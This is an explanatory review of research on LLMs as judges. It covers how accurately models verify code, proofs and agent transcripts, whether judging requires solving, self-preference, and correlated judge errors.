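GPT-4.1 approved nearly every proof step but rejected more than half of the correct modules. A judge's leniency therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model. The prompt may explain part of the difference, because Mahmud's standard format required the verdict before the reason. When GPT-4.1 had to trace the code and give its reason first, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct modules.

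Mahmud also compared planted bugs with bugs that models had made while writing code. On the same 42 designs, the 12 judges missed the natural bugs in 28 of 504 judgments but the planted ones in only 9 of 504. Tests that rely on planted bugs, including the one by Crupi and colleagues, may therefore overstate how well judges find bugs.

Judges also still grade some code too leniently. *DevBench* (2026), a code generation benchmark, analyzes 50 cases in which the judge's score was wrong. The score was too high in 31 of them, and in 12 of those 31 the judge had rewarded extra code that the task didn't require.

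### Checking a coding agent's work

A coding agent edits files and runs commands over many turns, so a judge may have to read a long record of its actions as well as the finished code. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on such records, which averaged about 49,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In each of 843 cases, the judge decided whether the agent had met one requirement from a rubric, a list of specific things to check. Human annotators supplied the correct labels.

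OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a balanced accuracy of 89.4%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 86.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 85.0%. Two groups of human annotators averaged 90.5% when their original labels were scored against the final ones, so the best judge was about as accurate as a human annotator. Only 145 of the 843 cases involved an unmet requirement, so small differences between judges may not mean much. Many requirements concern how the agent worked, such as whether it read a file before editing it. A judge that checks these well may still be unable to tell whether the finished code works.

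The three leading judges tended to make different mistakes, and their sets of errors overlapped by only 20.6% on average. This suggests that most errors came from the tendencies of particular models rather than from requirements that were hard for all of them. GPT-5.4 was often too strict and treated optional conditions as compulsory. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 more often overlooked missing steps. Combining judges might therefore help, although in Mahmud's Verilog test a majority vote of three models only matched the best single judge.

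Judges often mistook partial evidence for full success. One requirement was to combine similar tests into a single test that runs on several inputs. GPT-5.4 saw that the agent had done this for some tests and passed it, ignoring other repetitive tests the agent had left unchanged. Another rubric required the agent to read a file before editing it. The agent created a file and then edited it without reading it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the agent because it treated the new file as already known.

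Checking several requirements in one call saves money but can make these judgments much less accurate. On a fifth of the benchmark, Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, lost 31 points of balanced accuracy when it checked four requirements at once instead of one.

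## Must a judge be able to solve the problem?

A judge can sometimes grade an answer to a problem it couldn't solve, but models that solve more problems are generally better judges. It is harder to tell whether solving a particular problem helps a model judge answers to it. It seems to help a lot on graduate-level science questions. The effect is smaller on competition mathematics, where some models judge about as well on problems they fail as on problems they solve.

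### Is checking easier than solving?

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes the general point that anyone who can check answers can also find them by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference between checking and solving is the extra work of searching. Whether a clever method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

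The same argument applies to reasoning. According to *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a solver has to find a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while a checker only has to confirm that a given chain is valid. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says the "working premise" of several common methods is that verifying an answer is easier than producing one. These methods include best-of-n, in which a model writes many answers and a judge picks one. If verifying is easier, a weak judge could grade a strong solver.

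But the argument holds only if the answer comes with something to check. "8,053 is prime" is true, but the checker has nothing to multiply. The obvious way to check it is to try dividing by each of the 24 primes up to 89, which is the same work as answering the question. Computer scientists call the extra information that makes an answer quick to check a certificate, and many of the answers that LLM judges grade don't have one. To check a bare answer to a counting problem, the judge often has to count again. A written proof is closer to a certificate, but it usually skips steps, and filling in a missing step can be as hard as finding it was in the first place.

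Rejecting an answer can be much easier than confirming one. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians generally accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a flaw. Heawood couldn't prove the theorem either, and nobody did until 1976. A single flaw invalidates a proof, so a judge may catch a mistake in the solution to a problem that is far too hard for it to solve, but it has to be sure of every step to accept a proof safely.

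### JudgeBench and its baselines

Tan and colleagues released JudgeBench in 2024 to test judges on questions that a strong model found difficult. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the question only if some answers were right and others wrong. They paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because GPT-4o wrote both, a judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. Each judge saw all 350 pairs in both orders. If a judge picked a different answer after the swap, it was marked wrong on that pair.

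Under this rule, what a judge scores by guessing depends on how it guesses:

- A judge that flips a fresh coin each time scores 25%, because it has to be lucky twice.
- A judge that guesses but sticks to its choice after the swap scores 50%.
- A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, because its choice changes with the order.

GPT-4o scored 56.6%, which Tan and colleagues describe as slightly better than random guessing. That description is fair if GPT-4o's guesses were consistent. Assuming that it recognised the right answer in some pairs and guessed in the rest, its score means that it recognised the right answer in 13% of pairs if its guesses were consistent, and in 42% if they were coin flips. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 80.9% at its highest setting, which means that it recognised the right answer in between 62% and 75% of pairs on the same assumptions.

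These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the best judge in the 2026 test by Norman and colleagues scored 96%. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Judging the Justification* (October 2026) still requires a judge to be right in both orders.

### Solving and judging the same questions

Tan and colleagues also had four of the models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. The table compares how often each model solved the question with how often it picked the right answer from the pair:

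| Model | All: solved | All: judged | Mathematics: solved | Mathematics: judged | Code: solved | Code: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

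The paper appears to have swapped Llama's solving scores for mathematics and reasoning, so the mathematics figure used here is a correction. The paper gives 63.27% for mathematics and 67.86% for reasoning, but 67.86% is 38 of the 56 mathematics questions, and 63.27% is 62 of the 98 reasoning questions. As printed, neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions. With the correction, Llama solved 38 of the mathematics questions and judged 39 of the pairs correctly, so it was barely better at judging than at solving.

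Overall, the models judged about as well as they solved, except Gemini, which was somewhat better at judging. These similar scores don't show that the two tasks are equally hard, because a consistent guesser scores 50% as a judge but almost nothing when it has to write a working program. The rule about order reduces this advantage for judges. GPT-4o's solving rate also depends partly on how the questions were chosen, since Tan and colleagues kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

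All four models were worse at judging code than at writing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37 of the 42 coding questions but judged only 27 of the 42 pairs correctly, and Gemini did about as well as chance. Tan and colleagues conclude that code is harder to evaluate than mathematics, where logical errors are easier to spot. That may be true of these models, but o3-mini judged all 42 pairs correctly, so the weakness isn't inherent in judging code.

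The team then built 270 more pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. Claude thus lost more accuracy than GPT-4o on questions that Claude had answered inconsistently, as one would expect if judging depends on solving. Claude may also be more likely to accept its own mistakes as correct.

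Results from one of the reward models suggest that a model can get better at judging without getting equally better at solving. Skywork, an AI developer, trained it from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that judged 45% of the mathematics pairs correctly. The reward model got 77% right, slightly more than GPT-4o. Skywork trained it to score answers, not write them, so it can probably solve a much smaller share of the problems. Some of the gain comes from the scoring rule, because a reward model scores each answer separately and the order of the answers can't change its choice. On the code pairs, it got exactly 50% right, no better than consistent guessing.

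### Can solving scores predict judging accuracy?

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, showed judges two answers to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, neither, only the first or only the second was correct. Random guessing would score 25%. Eight open models served as both solvers and judges. Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time on grade-school problems but only 61% on competition problems from the MATH dataset. The four strongest judges were right more than 95% of the time when both answers were correct, and did worst when both were wrong.

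The team then tried to predict a judge's accuracy from the scores the judge and the two solvers got when solving the problems themselves. For four large judges, these scores explained 85% to 93% of the variance in judging accuracy.

Most of this apparently strong evidence that judging depends on solving may have little to do with the judge. Stephan and colleagues fitted a separate equation for each judge, so the judge's own solving score had only three possible values, one for each dataset, and its effect cannot be separated from the difficulty of the datasets. The solvers' scores probably help because strong solvers are more often both right, which is the case that judges handle best.

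Qwen 2.5 72B was the best of the eight models at solving the problems, but the much smaller Qwen 2.5 14B judged more accurately on all three datasets. On MATH, the 14B model's judging accuracy was 62% and the 72B model's was 58%.

When only one answer was right, the judges tended to choose the one from the solver that was better overall. If the weaker solver had the right answer, judges often picked it less than 20% of the time. Stephan and colleagues could also predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from features of the writing, such as sequences of nouns and verbs, without examining the reasoning. This suggests that the judges didn't rely on the mathematics alone, but it doesn't prove that they ignored it, because style and correctness may be correlated.

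The team found a better use for the judge's ability than choosing between two answers. They suggest having the judge solve the problem itself, then taking a majority vote among its answer and the original two.

### Do models verify more than they solve?

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, reports that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. This held for multiple-choice questions, programming and problems that take several steps.

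Pandit and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, that a judge may not need to be as capable as the solver. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each grade the steps of its own solutions in Hard2Verify, their benchmark of Olympiad-level solutions. On all but a few problems, a model graded a larger share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly.

However, a judge needs very little skill to pass this test. A judge that accepts every step always has a verification rate equal to the share of steps that are right. If six of the ten steps in a solution are right, for example, both are 60%. To do better, a judge only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

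By this measure, even GPT-4.1 verifies better than the solvers solve, although it missed about six in seven of the wrong steps in the benchmark. It judged 63% of all steps correctly, and accepting every step would have scored 58%. GPT-5 judged 88% of the same steps correctly, so it clearly can tell many right steps from wrong ones. But comparing these scores with the solvers' accuracy doesn't show that verification is easier than solving for models in general.

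On easy problems, the same kind of comparison can make a useful judge look bad. In the earlier example, the judge that caught eight of the solver's ten errors was 89% accurate, while the solver was 90% accurate. Reports that verification is less accurate than solving are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were right. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also found that models accept correct answers more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and that they miss small errors in nearly correct solutions. These results are more informative than the accuracy comparison, and they match what Pandit and colleagues saw in weak judges.

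Claude Sonnet 4's results are a better test of whether a judge has to be able to solve the problem. Only four of its 72 solutions were right throughout. It still did much better than chance at judging whole solutions by all three models, passing 41 of the 42 sound ones and rejecting 93 of the 158 flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 78%.

This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, Claude Sonnet 4 had written 68 of the 158 flawed solutions itself, and Pandit and colleagues report that it struggled to find errors in work by the two stronger models. Second, it correctly identified the first wrong step in only 26% of the flawed solutions. Pandit and colleagues also observe that the ranking of judges roughly follows mathematical ability, and suggest that some minimum level of solving ability may be necessary.

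### A judge that solves the problem first

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn the argument that judging means solving again into a formula. They imagine a judge that works out its own answer, which is right with probability *c*, and accepts the solver's answer only if the two match. The question has *k* possible answers, and the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones. The judge then accepts a correct answer with probability *c*, and a wrong one with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). This gives:

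balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

If a judge solves 60% of four-option questions and accepts only answers that match its own, it accepts 60% of the correct answers and about 13% of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 73%. A judge that solves only 25%, the same as guessing, has a balanced accuracy of 50%, and its verdicts are worthless. When an answer can be almost anything, two wrong answers rarely match by accident, and balanced accuracy approaches (1 + *c*)/2, where *c* is the share of questions the judge solves. The judge that solves 60% would then reach 80%.

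Real judges should usually do worse than this, because a judge often makes the same mistake as the solver and so accepts the wrong answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verification helps less as the solver and the judge become more similar.

Chen and colleagues limit the formula to questions with a single right answer, where the judge has no rubric, outside evidence or easy check. The formula fits proofs badly. It implies that a judge that can't solve the problem should reject most correct answers, but weak judges in Hard2Verify accepted nearly all of them. Those judges seem to have approved steps unless something looked wrong, and they can't have been rejecting every proof that differed from their own solution.

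To test the formula, the team measured how often a judge gave a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one. This measure is called AUC. Guessing would give 50%, and for a yes-or-no verdict AUC equals balanced accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet solved 27% of a set of research-level mathematics questions with five options, so the formula's limit was 54%. As a judge, it scored 49%. On factual questions it solved 57%, and as a judge it scored 74% against a limit of 78%.

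Another judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, solved 73% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and scored 76% as a judge of them. On the research mathematics, it solved 8% and scored 31% as a judge. Both judging scores come from the same model, so a difference in general ability between models can't explain the gap, but other differences between the two sets of questions could. The model also reached its length limit before answering 75% of the mathematics questions, so 8% may understate what it can solve.

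Differences in difficulty between questions can also make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a solver answers an easy question and a hard one ten times each, getting nine right answers to the easy question and one to the hard one. A judge that accepts every answer to the easy question and rejects every answer to the hard one, without reading any of them, will accept nine of the ten correct answers and reject nine of the ten wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones on either question.

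Chen and colleagues avoid this by comparing only answers to the same question. On the factual questions, this lowered Claude Sonnet's score from 86% to the 74% given above. The DeepSeek figures don't have this correction. JudgeBench doesn't have this problem, because both answers in a pair are always to the same question.

### Solved and unsolved problems

Comparing different models can't show that judging depends on solving, because a larger model with better training may be better at both without either skill depending on the other. Zhou and colleagues also found that better solvers tend to be better judges, although the strength of the link varied with problem difficulty. A more direct approach is to compare a single model's verdicts on problems it solves with its verdicts on problems it fails.

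A model that can solve a problem can still misjudge answers to it. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 12 models solve problems and, separately, choose between a right and a wrong answer to each one. On average across three sets of questions, the models chose the wrong answer on 14% to 37% of the problems they had solved.

In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting x = 4 and y = 7 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2. The point is therefore (8, 2), and the answer is 10. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B found this answer when asked to solve the problem, but as a judge it preferred a solution that had wrongly halved the 4 to get the point (2, 2) and a sum of 4.

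Whether solving is necessary depends on the problems that a model fails. Sun and colleagues don't report accuracy on these separately, but their other figures determine it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for instance, solved 71.7% of the GPQA questions and judged 75.5% of those correctly, which accounts for 54.1 percentage points of its overall judging accuracy of 66.0%. The other 11.9 points must come from the 28.3% of questions that it failed, so its accuracy on those was 42%. The same calculation for four general models gives:

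| Judge | MATH: solved problems | MATH: unsolved problems | GPQA: solved problems | GPQA: unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 68% | 56% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75% | 68% | 63% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85% | 72% | 53% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93% | 94% | 76% | 42% |

On the GPQA questions they couldn't solve, none of these models judged meaningfully better than the 50% expected from guessing. On MATH, all four did clearly better than guessing even on problems they had failed, and two were almost equally accurate whether or not they had solved the problem. A likely reason is that a judge can check a mathematics solution step by step, while a science question may depend on a fact the judge doesn't know. This fits with *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which found that mathematical and logical tasks benefit most from verification.

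The MATH result is tentative because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B failed only about 45 of the 512 problems, and some of those failures might have been careless errors that it would have avoided on a second attempt. MATH is also much easier than an Olympiad, so these figures don't show that a judge can grade proofs far beyond its own ability. On GPQA, the unsolved questions are probably harder in other ways too, which may explain part of the drop.

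Sun and colleagues also put the correct answer in the judge's prompt, which raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on GPQA from 66% to 93%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the model and the questions stayed the same. It shows that lacking the correct answer was a major cause of the judge's errors, at least on these questions.

However, a judge that gets better at solving problems doesn't automatically get better at judging answers. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve each problem before judging it. When they rewarded only correct solutions, its judging accuracy on a broader set of tasks with checkable answers fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. Rewarding only correct verdicts raised it to 62.5%, and rewarding both raised it to 65.5%.

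## Why do wrong answers get past the judge?

A judge is most likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes from a strong solver, whose mistakes are harder to see, or when the judge would have made the same mistake itself. Problem difficulty also matters, but on problems with a short final answer it mainly makes judges reject correct answers.

### Fifteen models grade one another

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks. A little over half were mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to Olympiad questions. The rest tested knowledge or verbal reasoning, and none of the problems involved code.

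Each model then judged answers from all 15 models, including its own, without a reference answer. For each solver and problem, the team picked eight answers, half correct and half wrong where possible. They measured a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate on it. Because every model both solved and judged, the team could change the difficulty, the solver or the judge while keeping the rest of the test almost the same.

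### Hard problems and rejected correct answers

The correct acceptance rate fell steadily from the easiest quarter of the problems to the hardest. The error detection rate showed no clear trend.

One of the hardest problems shows why. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour. The bags match only if Bob returns one of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3.

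Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, got this right. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, agreed that Bob had six balls to choose from and that two of them would work. It then insisted that Bob had to return the exact ball Alice had moved, gave the probability as 1/5, and rejected the answer. (Even on that mistaken reading, the probability would be 1/6.)

Zhou and colleagues estimated how common this is by having GPT-4.1-mini search GPT-4o's false rejections for mistakes in the judge's own working. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake. In the rest, either the judge hadn't tried to work anything out or GPT-4.1-mini found no mistake in its working. The figure is approximate because GPT-4.1-mini is also an LLM judge, although it had the correct answers.

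A judge that grades an answer by comparing it with its own can do worse than a coin toss. If it always picks a wrong option on hard logic questions with three options, it will reject every correct answer and accept about half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Some judges in the study scored below 50% on hard reasoning questions, and the team attributes this to comparing answers. Scores didn't fall below 50% in mathematics, where the answers weren't limited to a few options.

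Weak judges accepted almost everything in Hard2Verify. Proofs usually have no final answer to compare, and the solutions in Hard2Verify all came from strong solvers, which matters a great deal.

### Strong solvers make less visible mistakes

Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once.

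Nearly all of the judges showed the same pattern. It also held for judges that reason at length, for a model with 235 billion parameters, and when the judge was told to solve the problem first. The judges did better on correct answers. Most accepted more than 70% of them, and the rate approached 100% for the strongest solvers.

Two solutions to the same problem illustrate the difference. Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both choose 2 (probability 1/36) or both choose an odd prime (probability 25/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

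Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly and showed that choosing 2 and an odd prime gives an odd sum. It then included that case's probability in its total and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the answer.

GPT-4o made only one mistake, early in its solution, when it claimed that both numbers must be odd and overlooked the case where both are 2. The rest of the solution was consistent and arrived at 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd, confirmed the arithmetic and accepted the answer. It had just solved the same problem correctly while judging the other solution, so it could have found the mistake.

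In both cases the judge seems to have followed the solver's reasoning and looked for inconsistencies. This works well when the solver contradicts itself, but it can't reveal a missing case if every later step is consistent with the omission. With proofs, a judge may also fill in a gap as it reads without mentioning it.

The wider evidence supports this explanation. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. Wrong answers from stronger solvers had fewer of these problems. This fits the examples well, but it doesn't prove that having fewer such problems causes judges to accept more wrong answers.

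The drop from 68% to 17% probably overstates the effect of solver strength. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so they may share some mistakes. Errors in the benchmarks' answer keys could also contribute. When a solver makes few real mistakes, a larger share of its "wrong" answers are correct answers that the key mismarks, and a judge is right to accept those. The team used several programs and two models to recheck answers against the key, but this can't catch errors in the key itself.

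Some judges accept answers that contain no reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors in AI training, describes tests in which the "answer" was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted such answers 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Larger judges didn't reliably accept fewer of them. These failures have little to do with the difficulty of the problem, since the answers contain no argument to misread.

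### Where solving ability stops helping

On average across all problems, the models that solved more were better judges, and the relationship was nearly linear. The pattern is less regular when the problems are separated by difficulty.

- **Medium problems**, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average: judging accuracy rose steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
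- **Hard mathematics problems**, solved 10% to 30% of the time: balanced accuracy improved at first and then levelled off at around 65%.
- **The easiest mathematics problems**, solved at least 90% of the time: Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points.

On mathematics problems near the upper end of the hard range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both judged answers with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to solve a problem quite reliably before more solving ability helps, and that none of their models had reached that level. On the easiest problems, solving ability no longer limits a judge's accuracy, as the primes example shows.

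The 65% plateau doesn't apply to all LLM judges. Most of the 15 models date from 2024, and none of them reasoned at length before answering in the main test. GPT-5 later did much better on the Olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify. The effect of solver strength is more likely than the plateau to hold for newer models, because the three frontier judges in Hard2Verify showed a similar pattern.

### What a judge adds when it filters answers

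One common use of a judge is to filter many attempts at the same problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures how much this helps with a quantity called verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Solver accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If *a* is the solver's accuracy, *t* the judge's correct acceptance rate and *f* its false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts), then:

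precision = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

The gain is positive only if *t* is larger than *f*. A judge that accepts everything has *t* = *f* = 1, so its precision equals the solver's accuracy and the gain is zero.

Putting Qwen2.5-72B's two error detection rates into the formula shows how much they matter. Suppose that the judge accepts 95% of correct answers:

| Solver accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Precision | Verifier gain |
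|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 75% | 25 points |
| 50% | 17% | 53% | 3 points |
| 90% | 68% | 96% | 6 points |
| 90% | 17% | 91% | 1 point |

A strong solver gains less for two reasons. It has fewer wrong answers to remove, and the judge misses more of them.

Zhou and colleagues found the same thing when they filtered real answers. GPT-4o judged all 64 attempts at each problem, and the team calculated the share of accepted answers that were correct. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering reduced the gap between Gemma 2 9B and the larger Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. That reduction was unusually large. Across all the problems in a subject, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger solver.

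For strong solvers, the gain was at most about 10 points and often smaller. Qwen3-4B, for example, already answered 93.8% of the 181 problems correctly, and filtering raised this to 95.4%. GPT-4o was also hardly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B as a judge for strong solvers. A better judge made the least difference with the best solvers, at least among these older models.

Verifier gain is meant to predict how much results improve when a solver keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested this prediction on 144 pairs of solver and judge. The predicted and actual gains matched more closely with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the formula assumes unlimited attempts.

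The formula can still exaggerate the benefit, because it combines all problems into one total. In the earlier example, the judge accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. The solver's accuracy is 50% and the judge's precision is 90%, so the verifier gain is 40 points. But repeated attempts leave the solver's accuracy at 50%, because the judge accepts the first answer to the easy question and never accepts one to the hard question. Verifier gain is therefore better for comparing judges than for predicting how much one of them will help.

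### When the judge makes the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) isolates the effect of shared mistakes by using the judge model's own answers as the answer key for other models. A wrong answer counts as correct if the judge gave the same one, which inflates the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same family.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* examines judges that read the solution and give a verdict. In the study, 37 models answered questions from nine benchmarks, two of them in mathematics. In the main analysis, 21 of these models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families.

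Verifier gain was lowest when models judged their own answers and highest when they judged answers from other families. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The study may understate the advantage of an unrelated judge, because it counts DeepSeek's models as a separate family even though some are retrained Qwen models.

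Family membership is only a rough guide to how alike two models are, so for 12 of the models, the team converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the judge's solutions were to the solver's. Judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more similar to their own.

A second measure makes it less likely that this simply reflects strong models resembling one another and making mistakes that are hard to spot. The team calculated the probability each judge assigned to the solver's text, then subtracted the average for that solver across all the judges. Judges that assigned the text a higher probability than average still accepted more wrong answers. Because this compares judges of the same solver, solver strength can't explain the result, although other differences between the judges might.

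Another possible reason that models gain little from judging their own answers is that some already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A mistake that survives a model's first check is probably hard for that model to detect, so a second check by the same model adds little.

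### When a judge prefers its own answer

In pairwise judging, models often choose their own answer over another model's, which may be because they are biased or because their answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations by using questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the analysis below covers only pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

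A judge's preference for its own answer is deserved when that answer is right. The study measures this as the share of the judge's votes for itself that are correct. The preference is harmful when the judge chooses its own answer even though that answer is wrong. To measure this, the study takes the pairs where the judge's answer is wrong and calculates the share in which the judge votes for itself.

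| Judge | Mathematics: votes for itself that were deserved | Mathematics: chose itself when wrong | Code: votes for itself that were deserved | Code: chose itself when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 86% | 85% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 34% | 81% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 81% | 64% | 87% | 40% |

Qwen2.5-72B can score 97% on one measure and 86% on the other because it is usually right. If a judge has the right answer in 95 of 100 pairs and votes for itself every time, 95% of its votes for itself are deserved, even though it hasn't caught any of its own mistakes. A high share of deserved votes is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. Llama 3.3 70B has the same share in mathematics as Qwen2.5-72B but is much better at recognising when it is wrong.

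The 86% figure needs some caution because it is the unweighted average of seven percentages, one for each opponent, and some of them probably rest on very few pairs. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five opponents, but only 53% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. The judges in this test also had to give a verdict without any reasoning.

Judges chose their own wrong mathematics answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The rate fell from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B.

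Even when a judge does choose its own wrong answer, this may not be because the answer is its own. A judge that couldn't solve the problem might choose anyone's wrong answer just as often. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating several earlier experiments with a control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the competing right answer. Subtracting the reported difference from the original rate gives these results:

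| Judge | Mathematics: chose its own wrong answer | Mathematics: chose another model's wrong answer | Code: chose its own wrong answer | Code: chose another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | 25.2% | 38.7% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7% | 41.3% | 41.0% | 32.6% |

Across all experiments, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. In mathematics, seven of the 11 judges chose another model's wrong answer at least as often as their own. Qwen2.5-72B was the clearest exception, but it had only 20 wrong answers to judge. In code, seven judges showed a statistically significant preference of 1 to 10 points for their own answers.

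With this control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the remaining self-preference only in some cases and seemed to increase it in Qwen models. The improvement Chen and colleagues measured is still useful, since the judge picked fewer wrong answers, but much of it may come from better judging in general.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a stronger effect when models judged single answers to questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each solver's mistakes were, a judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A judge that accepts 40% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 61% and 85% of its own.

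This can happen without models recognising their own writing. A model that misreads an image when answering may misread it again when judging, whereas another model's wrong answer may come from a different mistake. For mathematics and code, the controlled comparison suggests that who wrote the answer matters much less than whether the judge can see what is wrong with it.

### Why checking again may not help

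Running a judge several times and accepting an answer only if it passes every time catches more wrong answers only if the judge doesn't miss the same ones each time. Suppose a judge misses half of all wrong answers and checks each answer three times. If every wrong answer has an even chance of passing each check, only one in eight will pass all three. But if half of the wrong answers always pass and the other half always fail, half will get through however many times the judge checks.

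*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses repeated checks whose errors are partly correlated, where each wrong answer has its own probability of passing. Wrong answers that pass almost every time limit how much repeated checks can help. The same applies to a panel of different judges if they all miss the same mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on a language task. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately:

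effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

A panel of nine judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391 was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

The figure for mathematics or code could be higher or lower. The leading judges of coding agents, for example, shared relatively few errors.

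Agreement between judges doesn't show how many mistakes they share. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), methods that estimate accuracy from agreement usually assume that errors are independent, and they fail when models share mistakes. If every judge overlooks the case where Paul and Jesse both choose 2, they will all agree on the wrong answer, 25/36.

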